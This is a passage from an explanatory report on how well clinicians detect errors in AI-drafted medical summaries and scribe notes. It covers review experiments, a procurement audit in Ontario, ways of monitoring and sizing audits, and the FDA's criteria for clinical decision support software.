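If any of the first four steps fails, the error can end up in the signed summary. If each step succeeded for 90% of the errors that reached it, clinicians would correct only 66% of all errors (0.9⁴). Real review doesn't always follow these steps, because doctors can recognize some errors from memory without opening the record. Experiments so far suggest that doctors remove most invented statements about patients they have just treated, but miss many plausible changes and omissions.

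### Reaching the record and having time to read it

Doctors who write up their own patient's stay can usually open the whole record, and they remember much of what happened. A family doctor who receives the finished summary often has neither the full record nor any memory of the stay. Memory also fades. According to Taylor and colleagues, physicians at Davis usually rated drafts of their own visit notes on the same day, a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. A doctor clearing a backlog of notes at the weekend will remember less.

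Seeing the notes that the model used does not always let clinicians catch an error, because the error can be in which notes were selected, as in the earlier warfarin example.

Clinicians can get access to the patient record more easily than they can find time to check a draft against it. In the VeriFact test, they needed 2.4 minutes per statement, and ordinary review is much quicker. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, gives a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit a whole AI-drafted note in simulation.

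Emergency physicians in Seoul were faster still in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), the South Korean study whose quality scores JUCM reported. Six physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, took an hour's break, and then edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

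At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 130 words in 32 seconds, so the physicians can't have compared much of each draft with the record. They may not have needed to, since they had already written up the same patient. But this also means the time saved is probably larger than it would be for a case they had never seen.

### Errors that researchers planted

The most direct way to test whether clinicians notice errors is to plant some, because researchers then know what there is to find. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained an error. The researchers checked whether each physician edited out the errors before "sending" the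 replies.

In epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of 20 physicians missed each error in the AI drafts, so only 25–35% dealt with it adequately. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

The experiment was small, with only four errors and 20 physicians, and people may be less careful when no real patient will read the reply. But a reply to a message is short, while a summary of a long chart has more statements to check and a much larger source to check them against, so detection could well be worse for summaries.

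There is also evidence that review works very well. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it may matter a great deal who does the reviewing. In the dictated discharge summaries described earlier, professional transcriptionists, whose job was to check the text, removed about 95% of the errors, while the doctors who then signed the summaries removed only 16% of the rest. Most of the remaining errors, though, were harmless slips in English, which a busy doctor might reasonably leave alone.

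### Automation bias

One reason a doctor might miss an error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the size of this bias.

Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

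These radiologists had the mammogram on the screen and still followed the suggestion. So giving reviewers the evidence doesn't guarantee that they will judge it independently.

The effect may be larger or smaller for summaries. Rating a mammogram requires judgment, so a radiologist who is unsure has some reason to defer to a second opinion. A wrong drug dose in a summary contradicts a written order, so a doctor who checks the order can see the error. People might also trust fluent AI text more than a bare rating, but the review found no study that had tested this directly.

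### A trial in a pediatric emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted in October 2026, describes a randomized trial that shows in more detail what doctors notice in AI-drafted discharge documents. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a pediatric emergency department to either a document that staff assembled from a template as usual or one drafted by an AI model. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

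Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. How well they did depended heavily on the type of error.

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected | Still in the signed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The numbers are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. It probably arises because readers have to do different things to catch the two kinds of error. An unsupported addition often describes something the doctor knows did not happen, such as advice that nobody gave, so the doctor can recognize it from memory and delete it.

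When a model expands an abbreviation wrongly, the error replaces the correct text, so nothing is obviously missing or added. The wrong statement may even be true. Suppose a doctor examines a boy with a cough and types "no CP", meaning no chest pain, and the model expands it to "no cerebral palsy". The boy doesn't have cerebral palsy, so the sentence looks fine. To catch the error, the doctor has to remember or look up the original shorthand and notice that the chest pain finding is missing. Doctors may also read their intended meaning into the text.

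This explanation is an inference from the pattern of errors. Some doctors may have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it seemed harmless. Comparing drafts with signed documents can't show whether a doctor missed an error or chose not to correct it.

The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring about ordinary visits to this department, but only 58 of the records began as AI drafts, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in such records could still be as high as about 5%. Many children also leave an emergency department with a minor illness and few drugs. A wrong expansion has more chances to harm an older patient with a dozen diagnoses. Families understood the documents about equally well with or without AI drafts.

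### Omissions and the limits of feedback

A reviewer has to expect a fact to notice that it has been left out. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed most of the omissions and most of the objective errors. Fox and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that physicians catch both about equally often, but with only four planted errors, it couldn't have detected a moderate difference.

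The Seoul study shows that doctors and an AI draft can overlook the same things. Song and colleagues found omissions in six of the 50 drafts, then checked the notes that the six physicians had written by hand for those six patients. In 21 of the 36 notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item. They conclude that these items were probably of low importance. That may be right, but doctors also often leave out pending test results, which can be very important. A reviewer who would not have written something down is unlikely to notice that it is missing from a draft.

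Flagging likely errors for the reviewer may help. In a small test of *CARE*, the safety layer that does this, three clinicians reviewed some summaries with flags and others without. All three covered more of the true omissions with flags. Part of this gain is automatic, because an omission counted as covered if the software flagged it, even if the clinician did nothing about it. But the clinicians also highlighted more omissions themselves, including about half of those the software had flagged.

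If reviewers miss errors, their feedback will undercount them. An example is the discharge-summary pilot that Grolleau and colleagues ran at Stanford for ten weeks in 2025, on a general medicine unit staffed by 11 senior physicians. Software based on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each summary, refined it and checked it for hallucinations, and the physicians received the drafts by email overnight. Epocrates reports that they could use, edit or ignore the drafts. They used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges.

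The pilot's error rates given earlier (omissions in 25% of summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%) include only errors the physicians noticed. If every faulty summary had one omission and physicians noticed a third of them, about 75% of the summaries would have had an omission. In the OmitEHR study, clinicians agreed on an important omission in 24 of 25 summaries by the same model, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The records and drafting steps were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

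The 2% figure for hallucinations is probably closer to the truth, because the Stanford software had already checked for them and the pediatric trial suggests that doctors are fairly good at spotting invented statements about their own patients. The figure for inaccuracies is less trustworthy, because wrong abbreviation expansions count as inaccuracies.

Feedback can also decline after a pilot ends. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital where 28 physicians piloted an AI assistant for a month. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and 1,028 people used it over five months, mostly to find information and to write or summarize documents. The volume of feedback was lower than during the pilot. A hospital that counted only reported errors could have concluded that the tool was improving.

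### When editing makes a draft worse

Editing can also remove correct information or add mistakes. In Seoul, three emergency physicians who had not written any of the notes rated the AI drafts and the edited versions from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

| Average rating | AI draft | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 3.98 | 4.23 |
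| Clinical usefulness | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Losing some content to shorten a draft can be reasonable. The fall in correctness would be more worrying, but the evidence for it is weaker. The raters agreed less about correctness than about anything else (intraclass correlation 0.39). They also saw each draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, conciseness was the only clear difference between drafts and edited notes, although this smaller analysis could have missed a slight fall in correctness.

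Editing seems to have made the drafts more useful for patients whom the emergency physicians had managed alone, but less useful for those who had also needed a specialist's opinion. The physicians may have cut details of the specialist's involvement that the raters wanted to keep, but the ratings can't show this.

The 50 drafts contained one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One fabrication is very little evidence, but the result fits both the pediatric trial, where doctors removed most unsupported additions, and the mammogram experiment, where experience gave partial protection. It also supports keeping the review step, even if editing makes the summaries slightly less complete, because a missing detail is often less harmful than a record of treatment that the patient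 never had. But review doesn't remove every false statement, as the New York study showed.

### Edit counts as a measure of review

Hospitals can easily measure how much clinicians change AI drafts, because the software can compare the draft with the signed version. But the amount of editing does not show how carefully clinicians reviewed the drafts or how good the drafts were.

At Davis, the scribe's vendor supplied this measure for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share of words changed by individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A physician who changes 2% of the words may be careless, or may have checked every line and found little to fix.

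The ear, nose and throat doctors edited much more than most, changing a median of 34.4% of the words, yet they gave full marks for safety to all 26 drafts they assessed. Family doctors changed only 8.3%, although some of the drafts they assessed scored below 2 out of 4. The edit figures and safety ratings came from partly different notes, and there were only three ear, nose and throat doctors. Still, they most likely edited heavily because they wanted a different style or more detail, not because the drafts were full of dangerous errors.

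Clinicians can also edit a draft without fixing its most serious error. In the simulation with patient messages, seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35–45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix each error, at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in place. The same problem occurred with real documents in the pediatric trial, where doctors edited 83% of the drafts but left 73% of the wrong abbreviation expansions in place.

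The size of an edit is a poor measure of its value. Restoring a missing "not" changes one word but can matter more than deleting a hundred words of harmless background. Doctors also differ widely in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors that included 141 users of AI scribes, 41% of users said they corrected nearly all the documentation and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less.

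A better measure is the share of known errors that clinicians remove, which the pediatric trial reported. It takes far more work than counting changed words, because someone first has to find the errors in the draft. Edit counts are still useful for flagging changes that someone should look into, such as when a doctor who used to change a tenth of each note suddenly changes nothing.

### Time saved and time needed to check

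AI drafts save time only if reading, checking and correcting them takes less time than writing from scratch. Writing a discharge summary by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. In the Stanford pilot, physicians saved an average of 2.9 minutes per summary, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet more than 65% thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary, TechTarget reports.

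The physicians may have been describing effort more than time. Their average work exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20, which the researchers considered clinically meaningful, although three of the ten who answered the survey reported a higher mental load. Results were also mixed in the UCLA trial of two scribes, where measures of burnout improved somewhat with both products but clinically significant inaccuracies continued (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*).

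Less exhaustion is a benefit, but it doesn't show that review is adequate. Clinicians could report less effort in a survey because correcting a good draft is easier than starting with a blank page, or because they accept drafts without checking them, which is easier still.

Checking an AI draft can quickly use up the time it saves. As a rough example, suppose a doctor would need 20 minutes to write a summary by hand, and reading and editing an AI draft with 30 claims takes five minutes. If the doctor can confirm 25 claims from memory and looks up the other five at 2.4 minutes each, the checks take 12 minutes and the draft saves three. If the doctor remembers only 20, the checks take 24 minutes and using the draft takes nine minutes longer than writing by hand. The 2.4-minute figure comes from clinicians who did not know the patients, so a doctor who knows where to look would be faster. But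 a doctor covering for a colleague would have the most claims to look up, despite gaining the most from a ready-made summary.

Doctors can save time by checking only the claims that could do the most harm if wrong, such as drugs, doses, allergies and follow-up. This is a sensible compromise, and many careful doctors probably do it already. But errors elsewhere will get through, and doctors won't catch missing facts unless they also look for what should be there.

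Unused drafts add to staff workload. At a large health system in New York City, 75 health workers used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, which gave them more to read. Every patient does need a discharge summary, but the Stanford physicians still used no AI text in 43% of discharges.

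Grolleau and colleagues warn that the benefit of their tool could disappear if hospitals respond to it by expecting doctors to see more patients. This would also weaken review, because the extra patients would take up time that doctors could have spent checking drafts.

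## Source links, testing and monitoring in hospitals

Besides relying on the clinician who signs a summary, a hospital can link each sentence of the draft to its source to make checking easier, test a tool before buying it, and keep looking for errors once staff use it. How much protection these steps give depends on how they are carried out. Some of the most convenient measures, such as users' ratings, are among the least informative.

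### Links from a sentence to its source

A source link lets a clinician click a claim and see the passage that is supposed to support it. The main benefit is speed. In the earlier example, a doctor spent 12 minutes looking up five claims, at 2.4 minutes each. If links cut each lookup to 20 seconds, the same checks would take less than two minutes.

How much effort a source link saves depends on how precisely it points. Yuksel describes an AI assistant at the Saint-Luc hospital in Brussels that lists the documents it consulted for each answer, and clinicians can open them inside the record. Verma and colleagues put the references for their heart failure summaries at the bottom of the page, but some physicians asked to see a source by hovering over the text instead of scrolling down. With either design, the clinician still has to find the right passage in the document. Parambath, Pulpo and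 Hartman built an interface that avoids this search. Clicking any sentence of the summary opens the single sentence in the original notes that the software matched to it by meaning.

Matching by meaning can produce a wrong link. Software might link "restart warfarin" to "do not restart warfarin" because the phrases are so similar. This mistake is fairly harmless if the clinician opens the link and sees the obvious contradiction. A link to an outdated passage is more dangerous because it can appear correct, as when "takes warfarin" links to the old March medication list in the earlier example.

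*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) gives an extreme example of how a real source can be falsely reassuring. The researchers told three models to cite a paper from PubMed, a database of medical research, for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 cited 577 different papers, of which 78.9% came from unrelated fields and only 15.3% were clinically relevant. Checking only that the papers existed would have missed this problem. These models cited papers from memory, whereas a summarizer can restrict its links to the patient's own notes, so its links should be much better. But the clinician still has to read the linked passage, not just confirm that it exists.

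Source links can't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence in the summary to click on. Software could instead highlight the parts of the record that the summary used so clinicians could check the rest, but reading the rest of a long chart would take most of the time the summary was meant to save.

Clinicians may also not open the links. Verma and colleagues had eight physicians answer 19 questions about the heart failure history of each of eight patients, sometimes with the record alone and sometimes with a summary as well. When they had a summary, the physicians used only the summary for 69.5% of the questions. This share ranged from 82.7% for past heart procedures to 27.6% for reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. The physicians answered 86.7% of questions correctly with a summary and 88.1% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

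The physicians said they valued the references, but every summary had them, so the experiment can't show whether the references helped anyone catch an error. No published study seems to have isolated this effect. Researchers could test it directly by planting errors in a set of summaries and giving working links to only half of the reviewers.

Shah and colleagues recommend that hospitals count how often clinicians open the sources, because people may check less as they get used to AI text. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at a workshop held by the British medicines regulator had the same concern. When Shah and colleagues described ChatEHR, it did not yet have links to the exact location of each fact, but Stanford planned to add them.

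### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Testing before purchase can keep a poor tool away from patients, but only if the buyer acts on the results. Ontario's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 AI scribes for health professionals to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose them.

Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran them through their software and sent back the notes, which medical professionals from two provincial health organizations assessed. All 20 scribes that won approval had made errors.

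| Problem in the notes | Approved scribes (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Fabricated content | 9 |
| A different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Key mental health details missing in at least one test | 17 |
| Key mental health details missing in both tests | 6 |

The fabrications included blood tests and a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned. One note read "no masses found", although the recording contained no such finding. A later doctor could take this to mean that someone had examined the patient and found nothing wrong.

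These errors had little effect on approval because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points, or 4%. A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, but the agency set no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on it and still reach the 371 points it needed overall.

The Auditor General recommended giving accuracy more weight and a minimum score, requiring live demonstrations, and having the software make clinicians confirm that they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario considered the existing weight appropriate but accepted minimum scores for future purchases. It agreed with the recommendation on demonstrations, though it promised only to consider using them. A confirmation button would be easy to add and would remind clinicians of their duty, but a click would not show that they had reviewed the note.

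The minister responsible for procurement, Stephen Crawford, replied that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors arose in testing, not in real use, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). CJME reports that the auditor general, Shelley Spence, pointed out that her own doctor had recently used a scribe during her visit. Crawford was right that these errors affected no patients, since the consultations were simulated. But doctors could buy the approved products from April 2025, and nothing in the test suggested that the products would make fewer errors in a clinic.

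A better argument from doctors who defended the scribes was that the results were old. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, Glauser (2026) quotes Henry Li, an emergency physician, who says that the tests took place in 2024 and that models have become much more accurate since. The results are therefore a poor guide to the scribes now on sale. The scoring was still flawed, because it would have let through an inaccurate product no matter when the tests took place.

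Two family doctors who use scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that the most important finding was the agency's reliance on vendors' claims about their own products. Their main concern was security and privacy, but the accuracy test had a similar weakness. The vendors produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but a vendor could still have run a recording several times and submitted the best note. If a scribe made a serious error in half of its attempts, a vendor that tried four times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one note without such an error. Canada's later national scribe program included live demonstrations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026).

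Two conversations are also too few to show that a scribe is safe. A scribe that makes a serious error in 10% of consultations has an 81% chance (0.9²) of making none in two. Even one that fails in three-quarters of consultations would pass one time in 16. The scribes were all tested on the same two recordings, so a single unusual or unclear drug name could account for many of the errors, and the results do not show that 12 of the scribes routinely get drugs wrong. A fairer test would use dozens of conversations with a range of accents, drugs and specialties, and the buyer would run the software.

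### What users report

The easiest way to monitor a tool in use is to ask its users. In Brussels, clinicians could rate each of the assistant's answers, choose a reason and add a comment, and the project team reviewed this feedback every month. During the pilot, clinicians rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). In five months of routine use across the hospital, clinicians gave 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of answers. Yuksel suggests that the pilot physicians gave more feedback because they were volunteers and knew they were part of a study. The hospital now doubts that ratings alone are enough to supervise the assistant, and proposes checking random samples of conversations and using software to detect unsafe answers.

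The few ratings that arrive can also mislead. One Brussels physician rated an answer positively but commented that it had not accurately reported the details of an eye operation. The only hallucination anyone reported in the pilot was a statement that doctors were considering palliative care. The notes didn't mention this, but the physician knew it was true. The comments were more useful for finding faults in the system. One physician noticed that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology reports, and the team traced an omission to pathology results that the hospital's software had not indexed correctly.

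A fall in complaints is hard to interpret. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) covers 107 pieces of feedback on another assistant. Error reports made up 78.6% of the feedback in September and 30.0% in December. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the developers fixed several problems between those months, and complaints that the software had confused speakers dropped after they switched to a different speech recognition service. But these percentages are shares of the feedback, not of the assistant's output, so they would also fall if the most frustrated users stopped using the tool.

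*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) measures success by whether clinicians accepted each answer during four and a half months of live use. Acceptance is a sensible measure of a tool's usefulness but a poor measure of faithfulness, because a clinician who doesn't notice a false statement will accept it.

### Checks that don't depend on users

Only about 5% of ChatEHR users give feedback, so Stanford also checks the output directly. For fixed tasks, such as screening patients for transfer to another unit, the team keeps a set of records with clinician-checked answers. It reruns the tasks on these records whenever the underlying model changes. It also periodically re-extracts some of the same patients' data and compares them with the saved version. This can reveal that a type of note has stopped reaching the model, which a test on saved data alone would miss.

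Clinicians can ask the chat window anything, so no fixed set of answers can cover every query. Stanford instead sorts the queries by task and relies on the LLM judge described earlier. Users gave positive ratings to 72.6% of the patient-history summaries they rated, although the judge flagged an average of 2.33 errors per summary. Besides false alarms, these may include errors that users missed or considered too minor to matter. This monitoring can't detect an increase in omissions.

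A hospital in Salford, England, used a model to monitor discharge summaries that doctors had written. For four years, clinicians had graded an average of 47 summaries a month for clarity, completeness and usefulness, and each took 8 minutes 35 seconds. Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, trained a model to recognize which entries in three sections clinicians had graded "perfect". The model then graded 107,000 summaries in about 14 minutes.

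The larger sample made trends much easier to see. If 70% of entries deserve the top grade, the figure from 47 summaries can easily be off by 13 percentage points by chance. With 1,000 summaries a month, the margin is about three points. An apparent dip in quality at the end of 2019 disappeared in the larger sample, so relying on the smaller one could have led the hospital to investigate a problem that didn't exist.

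The model agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of entries about actions for the family doctor and 91.7% of those with advice for patients. It did worst on medication changes. For that section, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.672 (a measure of how well the model separates the two grades, where 0.5 is chance), but the sensitivity and specificity it reports imply an AUROC of at least 0.709.

The Salford model grades the text without using the patient's record, so a clearly written follow-up plan could earn the top grade even if nobody had arranged the follow-up. A hospital could use such a model to detect when its summaries become vaguer or less complete, but it would need a different check for faithfulness.

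Monitoring also can't show whether clinicians do better with a tool than without it, which requires a comparison group. UCLA's registry entry, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes a trial that randomly assigns 284 outpatient physicians to use Epic's chart summaries or work as usual for 90 days, before the health system introduces the tool everywhere. Its stated purpose is to reduce physicians' mental workload. The trial began in February 2026 and has passed its expected completion date, according to the trial tracker Syfrah. A second trial, at the University of North Carolina, tests summaries from the company Evidently and measures workload, time spent in the record and clinicians' experience of documentation, according to Veeva's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden*.

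Both trials should show whether chart summaries make clinicians' work easier, but a hospital that adopts the summaries for that reason would still have to check whether they are faithful to the patient record.

### An audit of drafts and signed summaries

The most direct safeguard is to follow errors from the draft into the final record. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes such an audit at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. The AI had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 patient encounters, and 67 such recommendations appeared in the final documentation. The software gave clinical advice and did not write summaries, so these rates don't apply to summaries, but the same method can be used to audit them. The pediatric emergency trial also compared drafts with signed documents.

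For discharge summaries or visit notes, a hospital could do it as follows:

1. The software saves the text sent to the model, the draft, the signed version, and the versions of the model and prompt.
2. Each month, someone draws a random sample of summaries, including those that clinicians signed without any changes.
3. A clinician who didn't sign the summary compares the draft with the full record and lists the serious unsupported statements, altered statements and omissions.
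4. The same clinician checks whether each error is still in the signed version, and whether editing added new ones.
5. The hospital repeats the audit after every change to the model, the prompt or the selection of notes.

The third step uses the full record because some errors come from the selection of notes, which the saved input can reveal.

The hospital may also want to add summaries from occasional users to its random sample, since these users have less experience of the tool's mistakes. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the busiest fifth of users at Duke performed 59.0% of the tasks in Scout. If use is similarly uneven elsewhere, a purely random sample will mostly show how frequent users review their drafts.

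Suppose an audit of 300 summaries gives these results.

| Serious errors | Number |
|---|---|
| In the drafts | 12 |
| Removed by clinicians | 8 |
| Still in the signed summaries | 4 |
| Added during editing | 1 |
| Total in the signed summaries | 5 |

Clinicians removed two-thirds of the serious errors, leaving 1.7 per 100 summaries. If the next audit found only six errors in the drafts and four remained after review, the software would have improved but review would have worsened. A hospital that counted errors only in the signed summaries would see almost no change. With numbers this small, though, either shift could be due to chance.

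Chart summaries often have no signed version, so auditors can count the errors clinicians were shown but can't tell which ones they noticed. The clinician's next note may show whether an error spread.

### How many summaries to check

Serious errors may be rare, so a small audit can easily find none. If 1% of signed summaries contain a serious error, a sample of 100 would miss them all 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The hospital would need to sample at least 299 summaries to have a 95% chance of including one with a serious error (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05).

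| Aim | Summaries needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one error | 299 |
| The same, if reviewers notice only 70% of serious errors | 427 |
| Estimate the rate to within half a percentage point | About 1,500 |
| Detect a rise from 1% to 2% after an update | About 2,300 before and 2,300 after |

The last row assumes the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Finding no errors in 299 summaries would suggest that the true rate is below 1%, but it could still be 0.5%, or 50 seriously wrong summaries in every 10,000.

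Checking 299 summaries at the Salford graders' speed would take about 43 hours. Comparing every claim with the record would take about 360 hours, assuming 30 claims per summary and 2.4 minutes per claim. Checking only the ten riskiest claims in each summary would take about 120 hours, plus the time needed to look for omissions.

Fox and colleagues audited three scribes and found that most of the important errors concerned allergies and medications, examinations that could not have taken place, the patient's name or sex, or a diagnosis the doctor said aloud but the note left out. They also recommend checking for plans written up as if they had already happened, such as a blood test the doctor had only proposed.

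An LLM judge could reduce the work further by choosing which summaries clinicians read first. Clinicians would also need to read a random sample of the summaries it passed, or the audit would miss the kinds of error that the judge fails to detect.

Model updates are the hardest problem. A hospital that produces 100 AI-drafted summaries a week would need 23 weeks to collect 2,300 after an update, and by then the vendor might have changed the model again. It is much quicker to run the old and new versions on the same saved records, as Stanford does for its fixed tasks. Differences between patients then can't obscure differences between versions, so a smaller sample is usually enough. The saved set can also include plenty of rare but dangerous cases, such as the paused blood thinners discussed earlier. This comparison tests only the drafts, so the hospital still needs the random audit to find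 out which errors clinicians miss.

Hospitals that use the same product could share the work of checking summaries. If ten hospitals each checked 230 summaries before an update and 230 after it, their combined results would be enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, provided they all used the same version of the software and the same definition of a serious error.

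## What regulators and professional bodies expect

Hospitals that run audits like these mostly do so by choice. Legal requirements depend first on whether a summarizer counts as a medical device. If it does, its maker must show that it is safe and works as intended, and sometimes an outside body must agree before it goes on sale. For summarizers that aren't medical devices, regulators rely mainly on the clinician who reads or signs the summary.

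### The FDA's four criteria

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. FDA slides list five: administrative support, wellness tools, electronic patient records, software that stores or displays data, and clinical decision support, which helps a clinician decide what to do.

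FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the last exclusion. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the January 2026 version replaced guidance from 2022 that critics thought went beyond the statute. The new guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the law in other ways. To stay outside the device definition, a software function has to meet all four criteria:

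1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

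The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A summarizer meets them if it processes a radiologist's report, but not if it analyzes the scan itself. The FDA names discharge summaries among the acceptable inputs.

Summaries of repeated measurements are harder to classify. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. It also classes software as a device if it analyzes hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to detect that a patient is getting worse. Software that only repeated such readings in a nursing summary would probably not count as a device, because the agency is concerned with software that interprets them, but software that concluded "patient deteriorating overnight" might.

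The third criterion allows software to offer options but not to replace or direct the clinician's judgment. Software that gives a single specific instruction normally fails this criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules.

### Independent review of the basis

The fourth criterion matters most for summaries, because it depends on whether a clinician can check them. The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling:

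- state its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for,
- identify the medical information it needs as input, and the quality that information must have,
- describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies, and
- show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or corrupted data.

The most useful basis for a summary is the passage in the record that supports each claim. Linking every sentence to its source would help a developer meet the last recommendation, although the FDA doesn't ask for such links. The clinician also needs to know how the tool performed in testing and which notes it never received. In the earlier example, the statement "no outside records available" would give the reader a reason to look for the June letter about warfarin.

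The criterion concerns what the developer intends and makes possible. It doesn't require proof that clinicians check, although the FDA says some developers may need to test usability. A tool could therefore meet the criterion with links that few clinicians open, even though experiments have found that reviewers miss many errors.

The FDA takes automation bias into account and distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. An incomplete summary could cause the second error, for instance if a doctor doesn't ask about a biopsy because the summary omits it. The agency considers the bias worse when a decision is urgent, which affects how it treats emergency software.

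### Applying the criteria to three summaries

A plain chart summary for the earlier patient with pneumonia and a lung nodule might read: "Treated for pneumonia. Scan report describes a nodule in the left lung. Biopsy result pending." It uses written notes and reports, so it meets the first two criteria. The FDA's list of acceptable functions for the third criterion includes "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)".

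On a broad reading, that settles the question as long as the clinician can review the basis. But the guidance gives only two examples under this heading, and neither is a narrative written by an LLM. One recommends assessments before discharge, such as a pain assessment. The other gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up to help a clinician assemble discharge papers. On a narrow reading, the heading covers tools that collect items for a clinician to arrange, and the status of software that selects which parts of a long chart to omit remains unclear.

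It is also unclear whether a plain summary makes a recommendation. According to a footnote, software that only displays or prints medical information under other exclusions isn't decision support. A vendor could argue that a summary displays the record in a shorter form. But an LLM selects and rewrites, and if it turns a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy", it has done more than display the record. The separate statutory exclusion for electronic patient records doesn't resolve the question either. It covers the equivalent of a paper chart, but not functions meant to interpret or analyze records for diagnosis or treatment.

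The generous reading seems more likely for a plain summary, since the FDA mentions summaries and its guidance cites a 2014 federal report that counted "focused patient data reports and summaries" as decision support. Still, a vendor would have to infer its position from a heading and a few examples.

The closest example to an AI-written summary is radiology software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A clinician then reviews, revises and finalizes the summary. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for this software if the recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one. It would if the software analyzed the image, or if the recommendation used information that nobody could verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources.

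That last condition is hard to apply to an LLM because the guidance does not specify whether "information" includes what the model learned in training. A vendor can identify the radiologist's findings and the guidelines, but may be unable to trace what came from training.

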